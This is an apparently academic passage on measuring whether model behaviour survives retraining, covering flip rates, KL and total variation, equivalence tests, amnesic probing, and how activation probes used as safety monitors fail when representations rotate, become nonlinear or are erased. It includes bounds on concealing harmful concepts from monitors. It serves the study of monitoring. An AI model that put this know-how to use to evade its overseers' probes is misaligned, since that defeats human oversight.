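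The flip rate also needs a baseline when models sample tokens. A model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.7 will, on average, flip on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the questions between two independent runs, even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, or they can measure how often the comparison model flips between two of its own runs and look for a rate above that.

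### KL divergence and total variation

The finest measures compare probabilities. Let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the comparison model and the changed model give to token v at some point in a text. The total variation distance and the KL divergence between them are

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

where both sums run over all tokens. With natural logarithms, KL comes out in units called nats. It depends on which model comes first, so some researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

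These measures can pick up changes that leave every answer the same. In the invented cases below, only two tokens are possible:

| Comparison model | Changed model | Most likely token changes? | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 51% and 49% | No | 0.09 | 0.016 |
| 51% and 49% | 49% and 51% | Yes | 0.02 | 0.0008 |

The larger shift does not change the most likely token, whereas the smaller one does.

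The same formula for TV applies to whole responses, with the sum taken over every response the models could write. The probability of any set of responses then differs between the models by at most the TV. If the TV for a request is 0.03, the chance of a harmful answer has changed by at most 3 percentage points. The same limit applies to every other behavior, including those nobody thought to test.

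A large TV can result from a change unrelated to the target behavior. If the changed model begins every response with a greeting that the comparison model never uses, the TV is 1, the highest possible value, even if the rest of each response is identical. TV and KL measured over the full function can therefore show that the target behavior persists, but not that it has disappeared.

#### How divergence relates to changed decisions

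Researchers often report KL, which leaves readers to guess how many of the model's choices changed. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), Felicio measured how the two are related in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. Each copy and its original read the same text and predicted the next token at each position. Felicio counted a "token flip" whenever the most likely token changed, whether or not any answer became right or wrong. Token flips are therefore closer to disagreement than to the flips that Dutta and colleagues count.

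The share of token flips was nearly equal to the average TV. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. For KL, the relation was approximately

token flips ≈ κ √KL,

where κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. An average KL of 0.01 nats could thus mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens changed.

The square root appears because doubling a small disturbance roughly doubles TV and the shift in the gap between the two leading tokens, but roughly quadruples KL. Most of the variation in κ comes from averaging. If every token in a 100-token text has a KL of 0.01, the average KL is 0.01 and the average √KL is 0.1. If one token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have a KL of 0, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average √KL is only 0.01. One therefore cannot tell from the average KL whether a model has changed slightly everywhere or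 drastically in one place. The divergence was much more concentrated on mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, than on ordinary prose.

Felicio then registered predictions for Python solutions to programming problems, which the main study had not used, and tested eight of the same models on them. The ratio of token flips to TV stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, and the square-root relation also held. Three finer-grained predictions about KL each failed for at least half the models. In a second test on three new models, the ratio mostly stayed in the earlier range, but it fell to 0.91 for one model on code. TV is therefore safer than KL for comparing studies.

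These relations are less certain for models trained against a monitor, because compression disturbs a model's outputs much as random noise does, while training against a monitor pushes the model in a particular direction. Felicio did not test fine-tuned models and advises researchers to check them separately. The number of token flips also does not measure how much damage they do. At the same KL on mathematics text and nearly the same rate of token flips, one method of removing weights lowered a model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while another raised it by 4.8.

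#### From tokens to whole responses

Small differences per token can add up over a long response. For whole responses, the total KL is the sum of the KL at each token, averaged over the text that the comparison model would write. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

A small average KL divergence per token can still allow a large change in behavior. At 0.001 nats per token, the divergence over 500 tokens is 0.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √0.25 = 0.5. If the comparison model gave harmful answers 90% of the time, the changed model could give them as little as 40% of the time and still satisfy this bound.

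The true change may be far smaller than the bound, but it need not be. Suppose that the first token decides whether the model complies, and that training lowers the probability of complying from 90% to 43% while leaving everything after that token alone. The KL at the first token is

0.9 log(0.9 / 0.43) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.57) ≈ 0.49 nats,

and it is 0 everywhere else. Averaged over 500 tokens, that is just under 0.001. The harmful behavior has fallen by more than half, and the average KL per token has hardly registered it.

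Pinsker's inequality guarantees a change of at most 5 percentage points only if the total KL is at most 0.005 nats, or 0.00001 nats per token in a response of this length. Few changed models will meet that standard. It is easier to sample responses and count how many show the target behavior.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Counts from a sample are uncertain. Suppose researchers draw 100 independent prompts for each model and find the target behavior in 90 responses from each. The observed difference is 0, and its standard error is

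√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.042.

The 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 percentage points. A test would find no significant difference, but the data are compatible with a real drop of 8 points. With only ten prompts per model, the test would be even less likely to detect a difference, so a careless experiment would make the models look more alike.

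An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, so researchers must show that any difference is small. The usual version is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) credits to Schuirmann. Before seeing the results, the researchers choose a margin m, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They use one test to try to rule out a drop of m or more, and the other to try to rule out a rise of m or more. If they can rule out both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m.

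In the example, the 90% interval is about plus or minus 7 points, so the data support equivalence within 10 points but not within 5. The target-behavior condition requires only that the behavior has not fallen by more than the tolerance, so a researcher checking that condition alone needs only the test for a drop.

With a large sample, a test can also detect differences too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared language models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. On the puzzles matched across languages, a standard test detected a difference for four models, but none of those gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models in the analysis passed the equivalence test.

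#### Choosing the margin and the number of prompts

Whether behavior counts as unchanged depends heavily on the equivalence margin. In the summary-translation study, 17% of comparisons counted as equivalent under one margin and 42% under another, before the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Yet when Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

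*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin the data would support, so readers can apply their own standard. For the example above, that margin is 7 points.

Researchers can narrow the interval without adding prompts by giving both models the same ones. The interval's width then depends on how often the two models differ in the target behavior. If they differ on 6 of the 100 prompts, three in each direction, the standard error falls from 0.042 to √(0.06 / 100) ≈ 0.024, and the 90% interval shrinks to about plus or minus 4 points. The 100 prompts could then support a margin of 5 points, although the calculation is only approximate with so few differing responses.

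Singh gives a formula for how many prompts to plan for:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / m)²,

where s is √(disagreement rate) if both models get the same prompts. It is meant to provide an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true difference is zero. But both one-sided tests have to succeed, which brings the chance down to about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores it to 80%. For a margin of 5 points and a disagreement rate of 6%, the corrected formula gives about 206 prompts. With separate prompts for each model and a success rate of 90%, it gives about 617 per model.

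Many safety evaluations use few prompts, which makes their average scores less precise. Souly and colleagues calculate that their 313 prompts estimate an average StrongREJECT score to within 0.046 in the worst case, with 90% confidence. The same calculation gives a margin of 0.082 for 100 prompts, the number that *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses to track harmfulness.

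### Which prompts the measurement covers

Tests on one kind of prompt, however many are run, cannot establish how a model behaves on another kind. Klabunde and colleagues caution that two models may look alike on a set of inputs merely because the inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

Training methods often include a KL penalty to stop a model from drifting too far from its original. In the probe-training study by Libon and colleagues, training minimized

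probe loss + β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They computed the KL term only on answers to benign requests. This makes sense for their purpose, because they wanted to change the harmful answers and keep everything else. But it means that a low KL in such a run is no evidence about harmful requests. A model that matched the original exactly on every benign prompt in the pool would have a penalty of zero, whether it refused all harmful requests or answered all of them. Anyone who wants to use KL as evidence that harmful behavior persists has to measure it on harmful requests.

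Rare behavior barely affects an average, as in the earlier example of one harmful request in 10,000, and a small sample may miss it entirely. If a coding model inserts a flaw in one task out of 1,000, 100 randomly chosen tasks have a 90% chance of containing no flaws, so a test of that size would usually turn up no flaws whether or not the behavior had stopped. If a behavior does not appear in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a single case.

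It helps to choose prompts that often elicit the behavior from the comparison model, and to report results for each type of request separately. On a harmfulness benchmark with six equally large categories, an average drop of one sixth could mean that a model has stopped answering one category completely and has not changed on the other five.

### The 95% cutoff

The 95% rule that Fel and colleagues use to exclude damaged models is a common convention. Libon and colleagues apply it by dividing a model's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval (a test of instruction following) by the original scores and averaging the three ratios.

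Because this is an average, one ability can fall by much more than 5%. If two of the ratios stay at 1, the third can drop to 0.85, and it can drop further if the others rise. One of the comparison methods in the study, which trained Mistral 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, shows this on a small scale:

| Test | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
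| GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| IFEval | 0.45 | 0.46 | 1.02 |

The average ratio is about 0.96, so the model passes even though it lost nearly 8% of its score in mathematics.

Dividing raw scores also makes some losses look smaller than they are. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. The original model scored 0.31 above that level and the trained model scored 0.28 above it, so the trained model kept about 90% of the original's margin over guessing.

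The cutoff does not limit how many answers can flip. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the changed model retained 100% of the original accuracy while a fifth of its answers flipped. The cutoff also leaves out any ability that the chosen tests do not cover, which may include the one that the target behavior requires.

The cutoff also affects which model researchers study. Libon and colleagues saved several checkpoints during each harmfulness run and selected the one with the lowest StrongREJECT score among those that passed. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by luck, so the selected model may be somewhat more harmful than its score suggests. The researchers also tested the selected models on 40 new harmful prompts, which removes this bias, but with so few prompts the worst-case margin of error is about 0.13 at 90% confidence.

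## How activations can change while behavior does not

Activations affect a model's output only through what the later layers do with them. If those layers don't use part of an activation, that part can change without changing the output. The parts they do use can also change, as long as the later layers change to match. Either kind of change can make a monitor fail while the model's behavior stays the same.

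### Information a model contains but does not use

A working probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model uses that information. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers use only the first. If the second number is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, a probe that reads it has an AUROC of 1. Setting that number to 0 everywhere would make the probe useless without changing any output.

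Real models also carry unused information. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how the small language model Pythia-70m chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They found that more features marked a noun as plural than affected the verb when altered.

### Amnesic probing

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They tested six grammatical properties, including parts of speech and where phrases begin and end.

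Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe has weights w, the method replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w, so w·h′ is 0 and the probe gives the same output for every word. A new probe may still detect the property along a different direction, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The altered activations then go through BERT's word-prediction step.

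A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that BERT used the property, because removing anything from an activation can lower accuracy. As a control, the researchers therefore removed the same number of random directions, and they counted a property as used only if removing it lowered accuracy more. In a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the word-prediction step. If accuracy didn't recover, the method had removed more than the property.

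In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and before any removal it predicted correctly about 94% of the time. The table gives the results, and the figures in parentheses show the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
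| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Linear probes could identify phrase boundaries much more accurately than guessing, but removing this boundary information did not harm word prediction. The KL divergence between BERT's predictions before and after the removal was 0.01, compared with 3.21 when information about broad parts of speech was removed. At this layer, the intervention disabled linear probes for phrase boundaries and left the output almost unchanged.

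Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.87). With only six properties, a correlation would have had to be about 0.89 or more to be significant. The results for phrase boundaries are stronger evidence that a property can be easy to read without mattering to the task.

The large drops in the table are less reliable. To remove grammatical relations, INLP took 738 directions out of 768-dimensional activations, and supplying the correct labels afterward restored accuracy only to 73.8%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the target word hidden from BERT, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions. By their own rule, that result is no evidence that BERT used grammatical relations.

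Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the test for three of the properties. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. They then tried LEACE, which removes all linearly readable information about a property while changing the activations much less. LEACE left word prediction at 86.8% for grammatical relations, 71.0% for detailed parts of speech and 90.2% for broad ones, while random removal of the same size left it at about 94%. BERT does use these properties, but much less than the original drops suggested. This criticism doesn't apply to the finding about phrase boundaries, because removing too much exaggerates damage rather than hiding it.

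A property can also matter more for some words than for others, which an average does not show. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and removed information about broad parts of speech from the model's representations, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns.

### Testing use with a task that needs the property

Word prediction draws on many kinds of information, so it is an imprecise test of whether a model uses any one of them. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that a model can't solve without information about number. They gave BERT sentences with the verb hidden, such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", and checked whether it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To do this reliably, BERT has to match the verb to the singular "boy" rather than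 the plural "keys". If BERT relies on a particular encoding of number, removing that encoding should make it choose the wrong verb form more often.

The researchers removed number from the subject noun's activations at one layer at a time. Linear probes could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but BERT needed it only at some of them:

| Layer where number was removed from the noun | Drop in agreement accuracy |
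|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 22 to 32 percentage points |
| 7 | 9 points |
| 8 | 4 points |
| 9 to 12 | None |

Removing random directions lowered performance by 6 points at layer 0 and had no effect at the other layers. Removing grammatical number at the hidden verb's position instead lowered performance by at most 4 points before layer 9 and by 9 to 33 points from layer 9 on. This is because BERT passes the number from the noun's position to the verb's, partly through other words in the sentence, and has finished by about layer 8. The number can still be read at the noun's position after that, but BERT no longer depends on that copy for this task.

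BERT also encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Removing the verb-number directions from the representations of nouns did no harm. A probe trained on one kind of word can therefore miss the encoding the model relies on for other words.

Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model uses it and spurious if it does not. A monitor that reads a spurious encoding is fragile because the encoding can change without affecting the model's behavior. For example, a monitor that reads grammatical number from the noun's activations at layer 10 could lose all linear access to it while BERT still chose the correct verb forms. The same monitor would be safer at layer 3, where erasing the encoding would also damage BERT's choice of verb forms.

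### Rotating a representation and its reader

A probe attached to a functional encoding can stop working because the model can change how it encodes the concept and how it reads that encoding at the same time. In an invented example, each activation h has two numbers, and the next layer reads it by computing u·h, with u = (2, 0). A probe with weights w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0 uses the same direction.

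We now rotate every activation a quarter turn counterclockwise, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x). We rotate u the same way, so it becomes (0, 2), but we do not change the probe.

| | Harmful text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Next layer's result before | 6 | −2 |
| Probe score before | 3 | −1 |
| Activation after | (−1, 3) | (−1, −1) |
| Next layer's result after | 6 | −2 |
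| Probe score after | −1 | −1 |

The next layer gets the same results as before, but the probe now gives both texts the same score, so no new threshold could separate them. A refitted probe with weights (0, 1) would score them 3 and −1 again.

This works for any activation, because rotating two vectors together does not change their dot product. If R is the rotation,

(Ru)·(Rh) = u·h.

Everything after this point in the model receives the same numbers, so every response keeps the same probability. The change therefore meets even the full-function condition exactly.

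Solinsky and Pakhomov give a similar example in three dimensions and note that the equivalence holds only if no nonlinear function comes between the rotation and its reversal. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with 0. It leaves (3, 1) alone but turns the rotated version, (−1, 3), into (0, 3). Rotating that back gives (3, 0), so the 1 has been lost. The residual stream can be rotated more freely than the activations inside a layer, because each layer begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix that can be changed to undo the rotation, as long as the normalization step before it is adjusted too.

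A smaller rotation may barely reduce a probe's accuracy. In the example, the two activations differ by 4 along the probe's direction, and after a 50-degree rotation they would still differ by about 2.6. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment with a reward based on a frozen copy of the model, the direction separating harmful from harmless answers rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still worked almost as well as before. Measuring the rotation therefore does not establish that monitoring has failed, so researchers have to test the probe itself.

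### Five levels of monitoring

In the rotation example, the original probe fails and a refitted one works. Whether "the monitor" has failed depends on which of them the phrase refers to. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, each of which lets more of the original monitor change:

| Level | What may change | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original probe | Nothing | The original direction still detects the concept |
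| 2. Linear refit | The probe's weights | A linear probe can still read the concept at that layer |
| 3. Nonlinear refit | The weights and the kind of probe | The layer still contains the concept in some form |
| 4. Another layer | The layer as well | The concept is readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5. Another model | Everything | The concept is detectable in the input or output |

Success at level 5 doesn't show that the monitored model's activations contain the concept. A separate language model may recognize a harmful answer by reading it, regardless of what happened inside the model that wrote it.

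Level 1 is also slightly more lenient than real use, because the researchers mostly measure it by AUROC, which doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Fel and colleagues tested these levels on the classifiers mentioned earlier, which sort images of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. They made their own version of Waterbirds, a standard dataset that places birds on land or water backgrounds. In all 2,066 training images, the background matched the bird, so a classifier could get every one right from the background alone. The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds, which exposes a classifier that relies on the background.

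The researchers measured behavior by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handled worst. Ordinary training of the image model DINOv2 gave 51.6%. They then tried several training penalties and erasure methods meant to stop the classifier from relying on the background. The original monitor was a direction they computed before training, using images of the same 64 birds on both backgrounds.

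In one version of the experiment, the researchers froze the image model and trained only the part that turns its activations into a decision. With the penalties, this classifier stopped relying on the background, and worst-group accuracy rose above 94%. The original monitor still detected the background as well as before, because the activations it read had not changed.

When the researchers trained the whole network, classifiers that behaved similarly gave very different monitor results, so a classifier's accuracy did not predict whether the monitor still worked. Penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. Three of these penalties kept the original monitor's AUROC near 1, while those that produced the highest accuracy brought it close to chance.

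The middle-layer result mentioned earlier, where only a nonlinear probe still worked, came from applying LEACE at block 9:

| Monitor | AUROC for the background |
|---|---|
| Original probe at block 9 | 0.44 |
| Linear refit at block 9 | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe at block 9 | Above 0.98 |

Both the original and refitted linear probes worked again within two layers.

#### How a concept can escape every linear probe

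LEACE gives the two groups of activations the same average, which removes the difference that linear probes depend on. The groups can still differ in how their numbers vary together. Suppose images with water backgrounds have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while images with land backgrounds have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so any linear probe gives them the same average score, and here its AUROC is 0.5. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every water image and −1 for every land image, so a probe that can multiply them separates the groups perfectly.

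The next layer can make the concept linearly readable again. For an activation (a, b), it can compute

½(|a + b| − |a − b|),

which is 1 for both water images and −1 for both land images. A layer of ReLU units can do this because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Fel and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain why linear probes recovered after block 9, although they do not claim that DINOv2 used this exact code.

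Using amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues found the same kind of recovery in BERT. When they removed information about broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the target word visible, new linear probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 percentage points below their usual accuracy. When they removed it from layers after the seventh, the loss was 17 to 46 points.

### Three diagnoses

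Fel and colleagues identify three changes that can make the original probe fail. Refitted probes help to tell them apart:

| Linear refit | Nonlinear refit | Likely diagnosis | What recovers the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The direction has moved | A refitted linear probe |
| Fails | Works | The encoding has become nonlinear | A nonlinear probe at the same layer, or a probe placed after a later layer has decoded it |
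| Fails | Fails | The layer no longer encodes the concept | No known reader at that layer |

#### A moved direction

When the researchers penalized reliance on the background along one fixed direction, the network began to encode the background along another. They explain this with a small linear model in which the penalty is so strong that it blocks the original direction completely. Just after the block, a new encoding grows at a rate proportional to

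(strength of the model's remaining reader) × (correlation between the model's errors and the concept).

This product can be large even if the new encoding does not exist yet. If the concept helps with the task, blocking it causes errors that correlate with it, and ordinary training reduces those errors by encoding the concept somewhere else. The pressure to re-encode the concept disappears once the errors no longer correlate with it.

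#### A nonlinear encoding

A nonlinear probe can find a concept that the model does not use, so its success alone doesn't show that the concept still affects behavior. The researchers tested this in a small network that predicted a label from seven inputs. They repeatedly used a linear method to erase one of the inputs from a middle layer. At the end of training, linear probes recovered 12% to 27% of the variance in that input, but a nonlinear probe recovered 95% to 96%. Just after an erasure, the network was still right 79% of the time, about as often as any model could be. Without the erased input, the best possible accuracy was 61%, so the network must have been using the nonlinear encoding.

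When the researchers removed the nonlinear layer above the erasure, the network could no longer use that encoding and its accuracy fell to chance. The effect of nonlinear information on behavior therefore depends on what the later layers can compute.

#### Erasure

Some of the penalties on the last layer of the Waterbirds classifier depended partly on how strongly the activations encoded the background, so training could lower them by weakening that encoding. Under one of these penalties, the average activations for images with land and water backgrounds merged within each kind of bird, and, as mentioned earlier, even a nonlinear refit could not detect the background. A separate model could still detect the background in the image, but that would not show what the classifier encodes.

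Fel and colleagues argue that this was real erasure because their nonlinear probe was more powerful than the part of the classifier that reads the last layer. If the probe couldn't find the background, the classifier shouldn't have been able to use it either. The argument is weaker at earlier layers, where the rest of the network may decode what a small probe can't. A concept might also be spread across several layers or token positions, or depend on more complicated combinations of activations. They do not claim that their three diagnoses cover every possibility.

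A claim that "the monitor fails" therefore needs to specify which probes fail and at which layer. In the LEACE experiment, both original and refitted linear probes fail at block 9, but a nonlinear probe there and a linear probe two layers later still work. If only the original probe fails, an operator may be able to fix the problem with a quick refit on labeled examples. If every probe tried at that layer fails, the operator needs to look at other layers or monitor the model's output instead.

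## What preserved behavior implies about detection

Any particular monitor can fail while a model's behavior stays the same, as the rotation example showed. But if the model's responses still depend on the concept, some possible detector can find the concept in its activations. The model computes its responses from its activations, so a difference between responses has to come from a difference between activations.

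### From outputs to activations

To quantify this, consider one model and two kinds of request, with the concept and without it. Let R be the activations that a monitor may read. Let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of R on requests with and without the concept, and let Q₁ and Q₀ be the corresponding distributions of responses. Total variation distance (TV), which was used earlier to compare two models, is used here to compare one model's activations or responses on the two kinds of request.

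Pick any property A that a response can have, such as containing working instructions for a bomb. Let a(r) be the probability that the response has this property when the activations are r. The rates of A on the two kinds of request then differ by

Q₁(A) − Q₀(A) = Σ a(r) × (P₁(r) − P₀(r)),

where the sum runs over all possible activations. Since a(r) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when a(r) is 1 wherever P₁(r) exceeds P₀(r) and 0 everywhere else. That largest value is the TV between P₁ and P₀. No property of the responses can differ by more, so

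TV(Q₁, Q₀) ≤ TV(P₁, P₀).

This is a form of the data-processing inequality, according to which processing a signal cannot make its possible sources easier to tell apart.

Now suppose a detector flags every activation in some set D. Averaging its accuracy on the two kinds of request gives its balanced accuracy:

½ × [P₁(D) + 1 − P₀(D)] = ½ + ½ × [P₁(D) − P₀(D)].

The last bracket is at most TV(P₁, P₀), and a detector reaches that value by flagging exactly the activations that are more probable with the concept than without it. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) ties the predictability of a protected attribute to TV in the same way, and Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies the formula to monitors that read a single transcript from an AI system. Combining it with the inequality for outputs gives

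best balanced accuracy on R ≥ ½ + ½ × TV(Q₁, Q₀).

Consider a hypothetical model that gives harmful instructions in response to 92% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Because these rates differ by 90 percentage points, some detector on the model's activations must have a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95. If further training changes the activations but not the two rates, this remains true, even if a probe trained on the original activations now performs badly.

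One such detector takes the activations, runs the remaining layers, lets the model write its response, and flags the request if the response contains harmful instructions. It flags 92% of harmful requests and passes 98% of harmless ones, which averages to 0.95. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) uses the same method in a proof about fairness, guessing which group a person belongs to from a classifier's decisions.

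A balanced accuracy of 0.95 may still be too low for practical use. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, this detector raises about 217 false alarms for each harmful request it catches.

### Running the bound backward

The same formulas limit what a model can do if it conceals the concept. If no detector on R exceeds a balanced accuracy of 0.55, then TV(P₁, P₀) is at most 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, and the rate of any output property can differ between the two kinds of request by at most 10 percentage points. A model that gives harmful instructions on 2% of harmless requests could then give them on at most 12% of harmful requests, compared with the earlier 92%, so it would have lost most of the behavior specific to harmful requests.

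| Best possible balanced accuracy | Largest difference in any output property | Highest rate on harmful requests, if the rate on harmless ones is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 points | 92% |
| 0.75 | 50 points | 52% |
| 0.55 | 10 points | 12% |
| 0.50 | 0 points | 2% |

Partial concealment requires much less change in behavior than full concealment. If no monitor could exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.75, every monitor would be poor, yet the model could still comply with half of all harmful requests. The table also applies to AUROC, because a detector's yes-or-no verdicts have an AUROC equal to their balanced accuracy.

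The bound limits the difference between the two rates but not how high they are. A model could also satisfy it by giving harmful instructions on 92% of harmful requests and 82% of harmless ones. Its activations would reveal little about which requests were harmful, but anyone who read a few responses would notice the problem. A coding model that put a flaw in every program would be harder to catch by reading its output, and its activations would not have to distinguish one task from another.

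### Which activations the argument covers

The derivation assumes that the response depends on the request only through R. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) works out when transformer activations meet this condition. Each layer takes input only from the layer below, so one layer's activations at all token positions so far determine what the deeper layers compute at those positions. The activation at a single position is not enough, because the next layer also uses activations from earlier positions.

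A probe on the last token of a prompt could fall to chance accuracy while the concept still affects the output through another token. Lasri and colleagues similarly found in grammar experiments that BERT passed a noun's number to the verb partly through other words in the sentence.

For long responses, R must include either every layer at the prompt's positions or the chosen layer at both the prompt's and the response's positions. When a model writes its tenth token, the lower layers at that position draw on the prompt's activations in those same layers, which a probe on the prompt at layer 31 doesn't read.

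Adding activations to R can only raise the upper limit on detection. As Denamganaï points out, it does not guarantee that a monitor with limited computing power will extract more information.

### The ideal detector and real ones

The best detector in the bound compares P₁(r) with P₀(r) for each activation, so building it requires knowing the exact distributions of vectors with thousands of numbers. Researchers have only labeled examples, so they can report that every detector they tried stayed below 0.55, but a better one may exist. In the LEACE experiment on bird images, for instance, the refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59. If no detector could do better, TV would be at most 0.18, but the nonlinear probe did far better.

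For language models, the best possible detector is usually perfect. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The proof covers transformers that start from random weights, use smooth functions throughout and are trained for a finite number of gradient descent steps. It does not cover models with quantized weights, and someone could deliberately break the property, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. But in billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position in one layer.

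If no prompt belongs to both kinds of request, their activations do not overlap either. TV(P₁, P₀) is then 1, and an ideal detector makes no mistakes, even on a model that ignores the concept. So if a "detector" can be any mathematical function, the premise that no detector exceeds 0.55 is almost never true of a concept in the prompt. When researchers say that a language model's layer no longer encodes such a concept, they can only mean that practical detectors cannot find it.

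The backward bound becomes useful again for a limited class of detectors if the class includes one that runs the rest of the model and grades the response. That detector's balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the difference in the rate of the behavior, so if no detector in the class exceeds 0.55, the rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. The class therefore has to be at least as powerful as the model's remaining layers combined with a judge that recognizes the behavior.

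Linear probes rarely meet this standard. They can meet it when the model is a classifier that applies a single linear rule to its last layer, because a probe can copy that rule. A detector that finishes the model's computation always meets the standard, but it is effectively an output monitor and lacks the low compute requirements that make probes attractive.

#### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of how much a limited reader can extract. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear ones, and let C be the concept. A predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. H_V(C) is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve without seeing the activations, and H_V(C | R) is the lowest it can achieve with them. The usable information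 is the improvement:

I_V(R → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | R).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the ordinary mutual information between R and C. If V is smaller, it can be far lower. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the message increases the usable information but not the mutual information, which no computation can increase.

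The previous section's example of a concept that no linear probe can detect shows the same effect. If its four activations are equally common, they contain 1 bit of information about the background. A linear predictor can use none of that information until the next layer combines the two numbers, after which it can use all of it.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) extends the idea to comparisons between networks. Two representations can differ when read by a restricted decoder and be identical when read by a more flexible one. An original probe is about as restricted as a decoder can be, because its parameters are fixed.

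The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information, so a response can be easier to monitor than the activations that produced it. A probe that uses little compute may miss a harmful answer that any person reading it would recognize, even though the activations contained everything needed to write it. Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate usable information from samples with a known margin of error, which grows with the complexity of the family of predictors. It is therefore much easier to get evidence that linear probes can't find a concept than evidence that no method can.

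#### Where a monitor loses accuracy

*The Oversight Gap* splits a monitor's shortfall from perfect balanced accuracy into parts. Let TV_V be the largest difference P₁(D) − P₀(D) that detectors in the family V can achieve. In an invented case, TV is 0.9, TV_V for linear probes is 0.5, and the probe in use has a balanced accuracy of 0.65:

| Source of the shortfall | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap that no detector could resolve | ½ − ½ TV | 0.05 |
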